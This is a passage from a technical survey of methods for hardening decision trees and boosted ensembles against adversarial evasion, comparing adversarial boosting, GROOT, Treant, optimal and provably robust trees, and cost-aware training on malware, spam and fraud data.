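Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, judged the method "not very effective" because it reduced robustness under L1, L2 and L-infinity. They instead changed how trees choose their splits. Their judgement seems too harsh for a defender who faces only sparse attacks, but one who is unsure of the attacker's limits could end up worse off than with no hardening.

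Training on several kinds of attack at once is an obvious remedy, but it can increase error. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) describes pairs of attack types for which robustness to one implies vulnerability to the other. In its experiments with neural networks, models trained on several types usually had 5–10% more error than models trained against each type separately.

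### Training on L-infinity attacks instead

Andriushchenko and Hein's experiments show that the same general method can improve L-infinity robustness when it trains on L-infinity attacks. They trained each new tree on equal numbers of clean and attacked points. They generated the attacks with a random search they call the cube attack, running ten steps per point. Each step picks about half of the features at random, moves each to one end of its permitted range or back towards the other, and keeps the change only if the score gets worse.

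They then used the integer program to find the exact robust error (100% minus robust accuracy). The table covers five of their eight tasks, with features scaled to between 0 and 1.

| Task | Budget | Error, ordinary | Error, hardened | Robust error, ordinary | Robust error, hardened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 0.4% | 2.3% | 89.6% | 15.1% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 0.1 | 1.7% | 5.5% | 99.8% | 14.1% |
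| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 81.0% | 27.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 22.7% | 26.6% | 55.2% | 46.8% |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit or roadworks | 8/255 | 0.9% | 1.0% | 6.0% | 8.4% |

Robust error fell on seven of the eight tasks and rose on the traffic signs in the last row. Ordinary error rose on every task except breast cancer, and on the digits it became almost six times as high. Under L0, hardening had not raised ordinary error. The results cover only L-infinity attacks, so they don't show whether these models became easier to evade by changing a few pixels.

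The hardened digit model still had many thresholds very close to 0 or 1, even though the attacker could move any pixel by 0.3. Andriushchenko and Hein object that any attack found during training gives only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and reducing that bound does not guarantee that the worst case improves. For boosted trees, they instead compute a tight upper bound and minimise it, which brought the robust error on the digits down to 3.8%.

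### Tests on census and credit data

Kantchelian and colleagues left open whether adversarial boosting would work on other kinds of data. Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2019), in *TREANT*, tested it on census, wine and credit records. They replaced the fast attack with an exhaustive search, so they trained on the most damaging changes available and did not rely on a weak attack for evaluation.

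Their attacker changes features according to rules, each with a cost, and is limited by a total budget rather than a distance. In the credit data, for example, the attacker can shorten a payment delay by a month, lower a bill by 4,000 Taiwan dollars or raise the credit limit by 20,000, each at a cost of 10. They measured the area under the ROC curve, which is 1 for a perfect ranking of the two classes and 0.5 for a random one. With a budget of 10, adversarial boosting scored 0.749 under attack, close to the 0.765 of their own method, which takes the attacker into account while growing each tree. With a budget of 60, adversarial boosting scored 0.622 and their method 0.744. On the census and wine data, adversarial boosting was slightly ahead at the smallest budget and well behind at the largest.

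They give two reasons why adversarial boosting offers no guarantee. The attacks used in training may not resemble those the finished model will face, and training minimises the average loss over clean and attacked points, which can be low even if the worst attacks still succeed. Both reasons are sound, but the comparison with their own method may exaggerate the gap, because that method used a random forest, and ordinary random forests generally withstood these attacks better than ordinary boosted trees.

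Adversarial boosting can also make the classes more unbalanced if the attacker targets only one of them. *Adversarial Training of Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei, 2019) used census data to model people who exaggerate their prospects to get a loan. Only people with low incomes have a reason to do this, so adversarial boosting added copies of low-income records only. These records already made up about three-quarters of the data, and one copy of each would raise their share to about 86%.

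The hardened model predicted low incomes too often. It identified 50.5% of the people with high incomes, compared with 63.5% for ordinary boosted trees. Under attack, 82.2% of its high-income predictions were correct, compared with 62.5% for ordinary trees, but its F1 score, which combines the two measures, was slightly lower (0.626 compared with 0.630). The problem does not arise with digits because the attack there changes both classes.

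Calzavara, Lucchese and Tolomei avoided it by keeping one loss term for each original record, a smooth approximation of the largest loss over all possible attacks on that record. Only finitely many attacks need to be considered, because trees can place thresholds only at values that occur in the training data. The F1 score under attack rose to 0.658. When they trained adversarial boosting with a small attack budget, it did poorly against stronger attackers, so a defender who uses it has to avoid underestimating the attacker.

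### Adding Square Attack examples once

In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarey tried a simpler way to harden XGBoost and random forests. They trained a model, attacked it once, added the attacked examples to the training data, increasing its size by 25%, and trained again. Unlike adversarial boosting, this method never generates attacks against the new model as it grows, but it works for random forests as well as boosted trees.

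Rajhans and Khawarey used Square Attack, the random search that had exposed the weakness of their XGBoost phishing detector. It needs only the model's scores. It randomly changes a group of features and keeps the change if the loss increases. The training attacks could change each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations. They then attacked each model with limits from 0 to 0.3 and averaged its accuracy across those limits to get a robustness index.

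| Data | Model | Index before | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | XGBoost | 0.372 | 0.755 |
| Phishing addresses | Random forest | 0.769 | 0.720 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | XGBoost | about 0.30 | about 0.37 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | Random forest | 0.184 | 0.340 |

XGBoost improved most on the phishing data, and its accuracy without an attack fell by only 0.1 percentage points. The random forest's index on network traffic nearly doubled, but the model remained easy to evade. Retraining raised its accuracy at a budget of 0.167 from almost zero to 0.32, and accuracy at the full budget of 0.3 was 0.07. Both retrained accuracies are below the roughly 0.5 expected from random guessing between two classes.

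The method did not help the random forest on phishing data, which was already the most robust of the four models. Its index fell under Square Attack and slightly under two other attacks. Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that training at the full budget was too aggressive for this model and recommend tuning the budget. The drop may be partly noise, because the same forest without retraining scored 0.793 in their main comparison and 0.769 here, a difference about half as large as the drop after retraining. XGBoost's small gain on network traffic is uncertain for the same reason, but its index also rose by 0.081 under HopSkipJump, an attack that uses only the predicted labels. This suggests that the model did not just learn to resist Square Attack.

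All the indices may be too high, because Square Attack is a best-effort attack and had only 150 queries per input. This matters most for the retrained XGBoost model's index of 0.755, because that model was trained on examples from the same attack. The attacks could also create impossible records, such as network connections with contradictory byte and packet counts, so some training examples may have prepared the models for inputs that no real attacker could send.

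## Choosing tree splits for the worst case

Retraining on attacked inputs changes a tree's training data but not how training chooses splits. To split a group of points, ordinary training tries every feature and threshold and keeps the split whose two sides are purest. A common measure is the Gini impurity, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of positive points on a side. It is 0 when all the labels agree and 0.5 when the classes are evenly mixed. A split's score is the average impurity of its two sides, weighted by the number of points on each.

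This score ignores how close the points lie to the threshold. For example, suppose there are five negative and five positive points, and an attacker can change every feature by up to 0.1. On feature A, the negative points are all at 0.49 and the positive points are all at 0.51. On feature B, the five negative points and one positive point are at 0.2, and the other four positive points are at 0.8.

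| Split | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Impurity | Worst-case impurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A at 0.5 | 10/10 | 0/10 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B at 0.5 | 9/10 | 9/10 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

Ordinary training picks feature A because it separates the classes perfectly, but the attacker can then push every point across the threshold. The attacker can't push any point across a split on feature B, so the stray point remains the only error. Chen and colleagues make the same argument with a similar ten-point example, in which the usual split is 80% accurate without an attack and 0% accurate under one, while a more robust split is 70% accurate either way.

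### The worst-case split rule

Chen and colleagues score each split after the attacker has done as much damage to it as possible. For a threshold $\eta$ on feature $j$ and a budget $\varepsilon$, the attacker can put any point within $\varepsilon$ of the threshold on either side, and cannot move the others across. In terms of impurity, the rule is to choose the split that solves

$$\min_{j,\,\eta} \; \max_{\text{attacks}} \; \text{impurity}(\text{left}, \text{right}).$$

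On feature A, the attacker can move any of the ten points across the threshold. If all ten end up on the left, that side holds five points of each class and has an impurity of 0.5. Feature B's impurity stays at 0.17, so the rule picks B.

The attack that maximises impurity differs from the one that reduces accuracy most. Swapping all ten points across the threshold on feature A makes every prediction wrong but leaves both sides pure. Impurity measures how well a tree could do if it labelled its leaves after the attack, but a real attacker acts after the labels are fixed.

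With $m$ points near the threshold, the attacker has $2^m$ ways to place them. For the Gini impurity only the number of points of each class on each side matters, which makes the search much smaller. In boosted trees every point contributes its own gradients to the score, so it also matters which points move, and an exact search at every candidate split would take far too long. For boosted trees, Chen and colleagues therefore check only four cases and keep the worst:

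1. No point moves.
2. All the points near the threshold go left.
3. All of them go right.
4. Each of them goes to the side opposite its original one.

This adds little computation to training, but it can miss the worst attack. Suppose four negative points are safely on the left and four positive ones are safely on the right, and each side also has one point of each class close to the threshold. The four cases give impurities of 0.28, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.28. An attacker who sends both of the nearby positive points left and both of the nearby negative ones right raises the impurity to 0.44. Calzavara and colleagues object to the four cases for this reason, and add that an attacker who knows about the defence will use some other case.

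The approximation still worked well on the handwritten 2s and 6s. Chen and colleagues modified XGBoost to use it and copied the number of trees, depth and learning rate from Kantchelian and colleagues' benchmark. The exact average L-infinity attack distance rose from 0.064 for ordinary boosted trees to 0.315, while accuracy fell only from 99.8% to 99.7%. Chen and colleagues suggest that adversarial boosting failed under this distance because its first few trees train before the later attacks exist and stay in the ensemble as weak points, whereas a robust split rule applies from the first tree.

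The gains were smaller on other data sets. On cod-rna, a set of RNA sequences, the attack distance rose from 0.034 to 0.054, which doesn't justify the drop in accuracy from 96.5% to 88.0%.

### GROOT: a formula in place of the four cases

The impurity of a split is highest when both sides have the same mix of classes, which happens when the same share of each class goes left. Let $N_0$ and $N_1$ be the numbers of negative and positive points, and $L_0$ and $L_1$ the numbers that are on the left whatever the attacker does. If the attacker also puts $y$ negative and $x$ positive points on the left, the worst case satisfies

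$$\frac{L_0 + y}{N_0} = \frac{L_1 + x}{N_1}.$$

Vos and Verwer (2020) solve this equation directly in *Efficient Training of Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial Examples*. Their algorithm, GROOT, takes the solution closest to the points' original positions and rounds it to whole numbers. If the attacker cannot move enough points to reach that solution, GROOT uses the nearest permitted values.

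In the example where the four cases missed the worst attack, the equation becomes $4 + y = x$, which an attacker who can move only two points per class cannot satisfy. The nearest permitted values are $x = 2$ and $y = 0$, which give the attack with an impurity of 0.44. The nearest permitted values are not always the worst case, so the formula can still understate the impurity somewhat.

The calculation takes the same short time however many points are near the threshold, so training time grows as $n \log n$ for $n$ points, like that of an ordinary tree. GROOT also tries more thresholds than ordinary training. A point at 3.3 that the attacker can move by 0.2 gives candidate thresholds at 3.1, 3.3 and 3.5, because the set of points within the attacker's reach changes at each of these values.

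A user can limit how far the attacker can move each feature in each direction, and can specify that only one class attacks. In spam filtering, for example, legitimate senders do not want to look like spammers. The setting $\rho$ is the share of points that the attacker can move. A defender who expects only some malware authors to adapt can lower $\rho$ and keep more accuracy on unaltered inputs.

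Vos and Verwer tested single trees of depth 4 on 14 small data sets with an L-infinity budget of 0.1. Average robust accuracy was about 56% for ordinary trees, 75% with the four cases, and 77% for both GROOT and Treant, the method of Calzavara and colleagues. On the spam data set, GROOT raised robust accuracy from 34% to 87%. GROOT trained in seconds, about a hundred times as fast as Treant.

On two of the data sets, ordinary trees did exactly as well as GROOT. Vos and Verwer thought this was because the data had useful features with widely separated values. For one of the two, a set of blood donation records, their later work points to a different explanation, that no classifier can beat always predicting the more common class.

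### When a later split gives the attacker a better option

A tree grows one split at a time, but the attacker sees the finished tree. The placement of points that causes the highest loss at the first split may no longer do so once the tree has more leaves, and neither Chen and colleagues' rule nor GROOT checks for this. Calzavara and colleagues illustrate the problem with a set of seven points, whose target values are −2, −1, 0, 2, 2, 2 and 2. The loss is the sum of squared errors, and the attacker can push only the third point across the first threshold.

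| Tree | Leaf values | Loss under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary first split | −1; 2 | 5.00 |
| First split that allows for the attack | −1.5; 1.6 | 3.70 |
| Right leaf split again, ordinary leaf values | −1.5; 1, 2 | 3.75 |
| Right leaf split again, Treant's leaf values | −1.5; 1.5, 2 | 3.00 |

The second row assumes that the attacker sends the third point right, where its prediction is 1.6 instead of the correct 0. The next split, on a feature that the attacker cannot change, puts the third point in a leaf with one of the 2s, and ordinary training gives this leaf their average, 1. The attacker now does better by leaving the third point on the left, where its squared error is 2.25 instead of 1. The extra split was meant to reduce the loss under attack but has increased it.

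Treant prevents this by attaching a constraint to every point the attacker can move. Later splits must not make the attacker prefer a different branch from the one that training assumed, a property Calzavara and colleagues call attack invariance. In this example, the constraint raises the new leaf's value to 1.5, which makes the two branches equally bad for the third point. The prediction for that point gets worse, but it was going to be bad anyway, and the better fit on its neighbour brings the total down to 3.

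Treant also drops the four cases. For each feature and threshold, it sorts the points into those that always go left, those that always go right, and those that the attacker controls. It then finds the leaf values $a$ (left) and $b$ (right) that minimise

$$\sum_{\text{left}} \ell(a, y_i) + \sum_{\text{right}} \ell(b, y_i) + \sum_{\text{controlled}} \max\{\ell(a, y_i),\, \ell(b, y_i)\}.$$

If the loss $\ell$ is convex, so is the whole expression, and a numerical solver can find the minimum without listing any attacks.

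Treant trains against the same kind of rule-based attacker used in the tests on census and credit data. Each rule specifies a feature, the range of values to which the rule applies, the amounts the attacker may add, and how much of the attacker's budget the change uses. Unlike a norm, such rules can describe a feature that the attacker can only increase.

This flexibility makes training slower. Treant runs a solver for every candidate split and computes all possible attacks in advance, so by Vos and Verwer's estimate its training time grows with the square of the number of training points and exponentially with the number of rules.

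Calzavara and colleagues report that trees trained with the four-case rule were even easier to evade than those from adversarial boosting. Andriushchenko and Hein found the reverse on six of eight tasks. The results probably differ because Andriushchenko and Hein tested with L-infinity attacks, which the four-case rule is designed for, while Calzavara and colleagues used attackers with rules and costs.

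### The best possible robust tree

Treant is still greedy: it never revises a split. Vos and Verwer (2021), in *Robust Optimal Classification Trees Against Adversarial Examples*, give the whole problem to a solver instead. They rely on the fact that a single tree misclassifies a point under attack exactly when the attacker can reach some leaf with the wrong label. Training for the worst case then needs no inner search for attacks and becomes one minimisation:

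$$\min_{\text{trees}} \; \sum_i \mathbf{1}\bigl[\text{some leaf within reach of } x_i \text{ has a label other than } y_i\bigr].$$

The solver chooses a feature and threshold for every split and a label for every leaf. For each training point and each split, it also tracks two yes-or-no variables, one for whether the point can go left and one for whether it can go right. Without an attacker, exactly one would be true, but both can be true when an attacker can move the point across the threshold.

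If the solver finishes, its tree has the highest possible robust accuracy on the training data for its depth. Greedy methods can fall arbitrarily far short of that accuracy. For example, when the label depends on whether two features match (both high or both low), no first split makes either side purer. The solver finds the right tree in this case, but the greedy methods GROOT and Treant find nothing useful.

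GROOT's greedy trees were close to optimal on training data, reaching at least 92% of the optimal robust accuracy in every case but one, where they reached about 87%. The comparison covers only cases that the solver could finish, which for most data sets were trees of depth 1 or 2. In a separate test on eight data sets, with 30 minutes of training per tree, the mean robust accuracy of the eight methods ranged from 69% to 74%, and a solver that started from GROOT's tree did best. Vos and Verwer recommend their approach for data with up to a few thousand points and tens of features.

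They also derive a limit on robust accuracy that applies to every classifier. If two training points have different labels and the attacker can move both to the same place, no classifier can get both right under attack. The largest number of such pairs that can be formed without using any point twice is therefore the minimum number of errors certain to occur under attack. In the ten-point example, only the stray positive point is within reach of the negative points on both features, so at most one pair can be formed. The best possible robust accuracy is therefore 9/10, which the split on feature B achieves.

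This bound also helps in choosing a budget. If the budget is too small, the attacker makes no difference, and if it is too large, the best classifier ignores its input. The earlier comparisons used arbitrary budgets, so some of their ties are weak evidence of how the methods compare.

### Counting worst-case errors over the whole tree

Guo, Teng and colleagues (2022), in *Fast Provably Robust Decision Trees and Boosting*, look for a compromise between greedy and optimal training. They first prove that worst-case impurity, added up over a tree, corresponds to a lower bound on the worst-case squared loss, because it counts each attacked point in only one leaf, while the real attacker can pick the worst of all the leaves within reach. Minimising it therefore doesn't guarantee a low worst-case loss. On some image data, the training error under attack rose as GROOT and the trees of Chen and colleagues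 added leaves.

Their own method counts worst-case errors directly. Before splitting a leaf, it checks which training points the attacker can already get mislabelled elsewhere in the tree. Those points are errors however the leaf is split, so only the others affect the choice. The method splits the leaf only if this reduces the total number of errors under attack. On the ten points, a single leaf makes five errors. Splitting on feature A cannot reduce that number, but splitting on feature B reduces it to one.

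The worst-case training error therefore never rises as the tree grows, although the final tree may not be the best. Because errors are simple to count, the method scales as $n \log n$. The optimal trees have a stronger guarantee, but the computation needed to find them grows exponentially in the worst case.

### Boosted trees

Worst-case training gets harder when many trees vote, since an attack that helps against one tree may hurt against another. Andriushchenko and Hein solve the problem exactly for boosted stumps (single-test trees). Under L-infinity the attacker can set every feature independently, and each stump depends on only one feature. If $S_k$ is the set of stumps that test feature $k$, the lowest score the attacker can force is

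$$\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} y F(x + \delta) \;=\; \sum_k \; \min_{|\delta_k| \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{s \in S_k} y f_s(x_k + \delta_k).$$

The search over all features at once thus splits into one small search per feature. Within each search, the score changes only at the thresholds, so sorting the thresholds and checking each interval is enough.

For example, suppose a positive input has the value 0.5 on some feature and the budget is 0.1, so an attacker can move the value anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. One stump votes +1 if the value is at least 0.45 and −1 otherwise, and a second votes +1 if the value is below 0.55 and −1 otherwise. A third stump tests another feature and votes +1 for every value within reach. The first two votes add up to 2 between 0.45 and 0.55 and cancel out in the rest of the range. The worst total is therefore 0 + 1 = 1, which is still positive,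 so the input is safe.

A deeper tree tests several features in turn, so its output is not a sum with one term per feature, and the small searches no longer suffice. The exact problem is then NP-hard. Andriushchenko and Hein fall back on the simple bound from verification, which lets the attacker choose a separate attack for each tree:

$$\min_{\delta} \sum_t y f_t(x + \delta) \;\ge\; \sum_t \min_{\delta} \, y f_t(x + \delta).$$

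For the three stumps, it gives −1 − 1 + 1 = −1, so it fails to show that the input is safe.

To train a new tree, the method takes the existing ensemble's bound at each training point, adds the new tree's worst-case output there, and minimises the resulting loss. It tries thresholds just beyond where an attacker could move each training point and, among equally good ones, takes the middle. It then prunes any split that doesn't improve the tree as a whole, so every new tree provably lowers the upper bound on the worst-case training loss. The worst-case loss itself could still rise while the bound falls, but it can't exceed the bound.

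The table compares their trees with those of Chen and colleagues at the budgets that Andriushchenko and Hein used for adversarial boosting. The robust errors are exact.

| Task | Error, Chen | Robust error, Chen | Error, provably robust | Robust error, provably robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 2 or 6 | 0.5% | 6.9% | 0.7% | 3.8% |
| Sandals or sneakers | 3.1% | 13.2% | 3.6% | 8.0% |
| Breast cancer | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.7% | 6.6% |
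| Diabetes | 22.1% | 40.3% | 27.3% | 35.7% |
| RNA sequences | 10.2% | 24.2% | 6.9% | 21.3% |
| Traffic signs, 100 limit or roadworks | 1.5% | 9.7% | 2.6% | 4.7% |

Provably robust boosting had the lower robust error on all eight tasks, including the two not shown. On the traffic signs, Chen and colleagues' trees were easier to evade than ordinary boosted trees, which had a robust error of 6.0%.

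The bound was tight for models trained to minimise it. On the digits, it put their robust error at 4.1%, close to the exact 3.8%. For ordinary trees, it gave 100%, compared with an exact figure of 89.6%. For stumps, training on the bound gave almost the same robustness as exact training in about a quarter of the time. With a budget of 0.3, almost all of the digit model's thresholds lie between 0.3 and 0.7, so an attacker cannot move the many pixels that are exactly 0 or 1 across them.

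Guo and colleagues use a similar bound to boost their own trees. They prove that the worst-case training error falls exponentially with the number of trees if each new tree does somewhat better than chance under attack on the reweighted training data. This condition is restrictive because every tree has to be robust on its own.

They tested both of their methods on 18 two-class tasks, half of them images. The table gives the average robust accuracy.

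| Training | Single tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 29% | forest 25%, boosted 9% |
| Chen and colleagues | 65% | forest 67%, boosted 55% |
| GROOT | 72% | forest 75% |
| Optimal trees (30-minute limit) | 73% | – |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | 75% | no average, three tasks unfinished |
| Guo and colleagues | 78% | boosted 79% |

The greedy method of Guo and colleagues beat the optimal trees, but its trees could grow to any depth, while the solver for the optimal trees was limited to 30 minutes and a depth of 4. On the four smallest data sets, the two methods were within about 1.2 percentage points of each other. The greedy method's advantage over GROOT comes largely from the image data. On one pair of photograph classes it scored 69% against GROOT's 48%, but the two were level on wine and on one set of movement data.

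Among the boosted methods, Guo and colleagues' method did significantly better than Andriushchenko and Hein's on nine tasks and worse on two. On three of those nine tasks, the older method hit the 12-hour time limit. The main advance is therefore in training speed, which is about ten times as fast.

### What each method guarantees

| Method | What training minimises | Guarantee on the training data | Growth with $n$ |
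|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, four cases | estimate of each split's worst score | none | $n \log n$ |
| GROOT | worst-case impurity of each split | none | $n \log n$ |
| Treant | worst-case loss, one split at a time | later splits don't invalidate the assumed attacks | $n^2$ |
| Optimal trees | worst-case errors of the whole tree | best tree of its depth, if the solver finishes | exponential |
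| Guo and colleagues, single tree | worst-case errors, one split at a time | errors under attack never rise | $n \log n$ |
| Andriushchenko and Hein | upper bound on the ensemble's worst-case loss (exact for stumps) | the bound falls with every tree | $n^2$ |

In these papers, "provably robust" describes the training objective, and a tree with such a guarantee can still be easy to evade on new inputs. A defender has to verify each new input separately.

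### Accuracy and training time compared

The most useful comparison of drawbacks comes from Gerlach and colleagues, who trained most of these methods on six data sets in 2025. They tuned each method, including its training budget, for both ordinary and robust accuracy. For testing, they set the budget so that attacks on an ordinary forest succeed about 10% of the time. The table shows median results for a small set of radar measurements (Ionosphere) and for 10,000 card transactions.

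| Method | Radar: accuracy | Radar: robust | Radar: training | Fraud: accuracy | Fraud: robust | Fraud: training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 92% | 83% | 0.15 s | 77% | 10% | 0.32 s |
| Ordinary boosted trees | 85% | 80% | 0.19 s | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| GROOT forest | 94% | 92% | 0.53 s | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Forest, Chen's four cases | 94% | 88% | 0.28 s | 76% | 73% | 2.2 s |
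| Boosted trees, Chen's four cases | 91% | 80% | 0.29 s | 74% | 41% | 3.1 s |
| Provably robust boosting | 92% | 90% | 36 s | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |
| Treant forest | 91% | 88% | 2,905 s | – | – | – |

On the fraud data, attacks with a budget of only about 0.00015 cut the ordinary forest's accuracy from 77% to 10%. The forest in the table had different settings from the one that Gerlach and colleagues used to choose the budget, which is presumably why attacks succeeded so much more often than 10% of the time. A GROOT forest was as accurate as the ordinary forest without an attack and lost one percentage point under the same attack. Provably robust boosting did slightly better than GROOT but took over a thousand times as long to train. Treant did not finish on any of the three larger data sets within the 48 hours that Gerlach and colleagues allowed for training, tuning and verification.

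On these figures, a GROOT forest is the sensible first choice for most defenders. Gerlach and colleagues largely agree, though they place the four-case forest alongside it. However, both kinds of forest took 10 to 100 times as long to verify as to train. Provably robust boosting took about a tenth as long to verify as to train, but this rarely made up for its slow training.

The four-case rule did much worse in boosted trees than in forests, and Gerlach and colleagues say they are unsure why. Guo and colleagues found the same gap in their tests, so tuning probably didn't cause it. Chen and colleagues reported large gains in attack distance for boosted trees, but a longer average distance doesn't necessarily mean that more inputs are still classified correctly at a particular attack budget.

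Special training is not always necessary. On the wine, German credit and census data, an ordinary forest tuned for robustness came within about two percentage points of the best method. High robust accuracy can also be misleading, because an attack can't change the predictions of a model that always predicts the more common class. Gerlach and colleagues suspect that some of their ordinary boosted models tended towards this on the fraud data. Equal accuracy with and without an attack, such as the 78% for provably robust boosting, is worth checking for the same reason.

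The comparison leaves out the trees of Guo and colleagues, which in theory combine a guarantee with GROOT's speed, so most of the evidence for those trees still comes from the group's own tests.

### Switching trees after an attack

Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) question how much any single small tree can achieve. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, they study rule lists, which are one-sided trees that try a series of conditions in order. Suppose all features are binary and the first rule labels an input negative if one particular feature is present. An attacker who may change a single feature can make any positive input satisfy that rule. Hsu and colleagues prove a general version of this and conclude that balanced data are unlikely to allow a robust rule list.

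One paper proposes keeping a Rashomon set, a collection of many different trees that are almost equally accurate, and switching to another tree when someone finds an attack on the current one. An attack on one tree often fails on another that relies on different features, and switching requires no retraining. The paper also cites an earlier study in which such collections contained individual trees about as robust as those trained directly for robustness.

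Switching trees reveals more about the training data with each additional tree the defender discloses, as Hsu and colleagues show. It also starts only after the defender has noticed an attack, and it offers little protection against someone who can inspect the replacement tree and compute a new attack.

Their theorem does identify a setting, binary features, in which the worst-case split rule loses its main advantage. With continuous features, training can place thresholds where few points are within the attacker's reach. A binary feature's only threshold is between 0 and 1, and an attacker who may change that feature can always cross it. Robust training can then only choose features that the attacker cannot change, or spread the decision over more features.

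## How the defences fare against real malware and spam

Someone who wants to change a feature has to change the program, email or account behind it. A detector converts a program $z$ into a feature vector $x = \varphi(z)$, and there is usually no way to run this step backwards from a chosen vector to a working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2020), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, list what an altered program has to satisfy. It must behave as before, look plausible and survive any automatic clean-up that the defender applies first. Meeting these conditions often means adding more than the attacker planned. If the plan was to change the features by $\delta$, the result is

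$$\varphi(z') = x + \delta + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ contains what Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features. These can push the score in either direction.

Suppose a linear detector gives a piece of malware a score of 1 and flags anything that scores above 0. The attacker can make two additions to the program, each of which adds several features.

| Addition | Features that appear | Weights | Change in score |
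|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, C | −0.6, +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Second | B, D, E | −0.6, −0.3, −0.2 | −1.1 |

With an L0 budget of 2, the best theoretical attack adds A and B, for a score of −0.2, but no real program can have those two features alone. The easiest real attack is the second addition, which evades the detector by itself with a score of −0.1. The budget rules it out because it changes three features.

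Some changes are also easier for attackers to make than others. Spammers pay less for a new domain name than for a new server, and adding a feature to malware is usually less likely to break it than removing one. An L-infinity budget doesn't reflect these differences, because it lets every feature increase or decrease by the same amount.

Robustness proofs about feature vectors can still apply to real programs. Pierazzi and colleagues prove that a real attack is possible only if an attack on the feature vector is, provided the limits on the features are loose enough to allow every real change. The converse is false, so a successful attack on a feature vector does not show that anyone could build a program with those features.

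### Working apps against the SVM and Sec-SVM

Pierazzi and colleagues tested the Drebin SVM and Sec-SVM, its version with bounded weights, on about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018. The attacker knew the weights and could only add to an app. The weaker attack only had to move malware across the decision boundary, while the stronger one had to move its score well within the range of benign apps.

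| | SVM | Sec-SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Malware detected before the attack (of 5,952) | 5,330 | 4,108 |
| Detected malware for which the tool produced an altered app, weaker attack | 89.5% | 80.4% |
| The same, stronger attack | 85% | 73.3% |
| Altered apps that evaded the detector | 100% | 100% |

Evading Sec-SVM required changing more than 50 features on average, which was more than for the ordinary SVM but added little to the attacker's work. Altering an app usually took under 100 seconds and never more than about 33 minutes. The altered apps mostly stayed within the normal range of benign apps on measures such as size, and the results differed little between the two detectors. Pierazzi and colleagues conclude that counting changed features overestimates Sec-SVM's robustness, which makes sense if one addition to an app can change many features.

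The 100% success rate excludes the apps on which the tool crashed. Pierazzi and colleagues blame the crashes on bugs in a research prototype, not on any limit of the attack. Still, the failure rate rose from 10.5% to 19.6% against Sec-SVM, presumably because the tool had to add more to the apps. They checked only that the altered apps installed and started, and relied on the design of the changes to keep the malicious behaviour intact.

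### Putting feature costs into tree training

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, build unequal costs into the training of trees. (They are a different team from the Chen and colleagues who introduced the four-case split rule.) An expert rates the cost of changing each feature as negligible, low, medium or high, with separate ratings for increases and decreases. The rating takes into account money, lost functionality and how suspicious the change would look. Each rating corresponds to a permitted change, so that the attacker can move feature $j$ anywhere in the interval

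$$[\,x_j - l_j,\; x_j + h_j\,].$$

Changes that are easier for the attacker to make get wider limits. When training considers a split at threshold $\eta$, the attacker can move points between $\eta - h_j$ and $\eta + l_j$ across it, where $h_j$ and $l_j$ are the most that feature $j$ can rise and fall. For example, if a feature can rise by 0.09 but fall by only 0.03, the attacker can move points between 0.41 and 0.53 across a threshold of 0.5. Fewer points can cross the threshold when a feature is harder to change, so training tends to prefer that feature to an equally informative one that is easier to change.

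The method then takes the doubtful points one at a time and puts each on whichever side makes the split worse. This greedy search can miss the worst case, but on four benchmark data sets it found a more damaging placement than the four cases did for 88% to 99.7% of the splits. In the earlier example where the four cases gave an impurity of at most 0.28, it finds the true worst case of 0.44.

The only security data in the paper are about 423,000 tweets containing links, of which 44% were spam. The 25 features describe the account, the chain of redirects behind the link and the servers involved. For example, Chen, Wang and colleagues rate the geographical distance a redirect chain covers as hard to reduce, because spammers use compromised or rented machines and have little control over where those machines are. They rate the number of tweets as moderately hard to raise, because a very active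 account attracts attention.

They trained boosted trees with 19 settings of the limits and attacked them with the exact integer program, which minimised a weighted sum of the changes. The table includes two of their four sets of weights. Cost A gives negligible-, low- and medium-cost changes weights of 1, 2 and 4 and forbids high-cost changes. Cost B gives the four categories weights of 1, 2, 3 and 3. The trees with equal budgets used the four-case rule, with the same limit for every feature.

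| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Attack cost A | Attack cost B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.4% | 0.9% | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Equal budgets, 0.03 | 96.6% | 5.5% | 0.080 | 0.070 |
| Equal budgets, 0.05 | 94.5% | 7.3% | 0.133 | 0.109 |
| Equal budgets, 0.1 | 91.9% | 12.0% | 0.156 | 0.133 |
| Cost-aware, model M2 | 96.5% | 4.1% | 0.106 | 0.078 |
| Cost-aware, model M6 | 97.8% | 2.7% | 0.104 | 0.090 |
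| Cost-aware, model M13 | 94.5% | 5.9% | 0.109 | 0.090 |

The 10.6-fold increase in attack cost that the abstract highlights is for M2 relative to ordinary training, but training with equal budgets of 0.03 already gives an eightfold increase. M6 is the best evidence for cost-aware training because it outperforms the equal-budget trees on every measure in the table. It has half as many false positives, and its attack costs are 13% to 30% higher across the four sets of weights.

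The advantage doesn't hold at lower accuracy. The trees with equal budgets of 0.05 are as accurate as M13 and harder to evade under all four sets of weights, though they raise more false alarms. They are also harder to evade than any of the 19 cost-aware models. Knowing the feature costs still seems to help a defender who wants to keep accuracy high.

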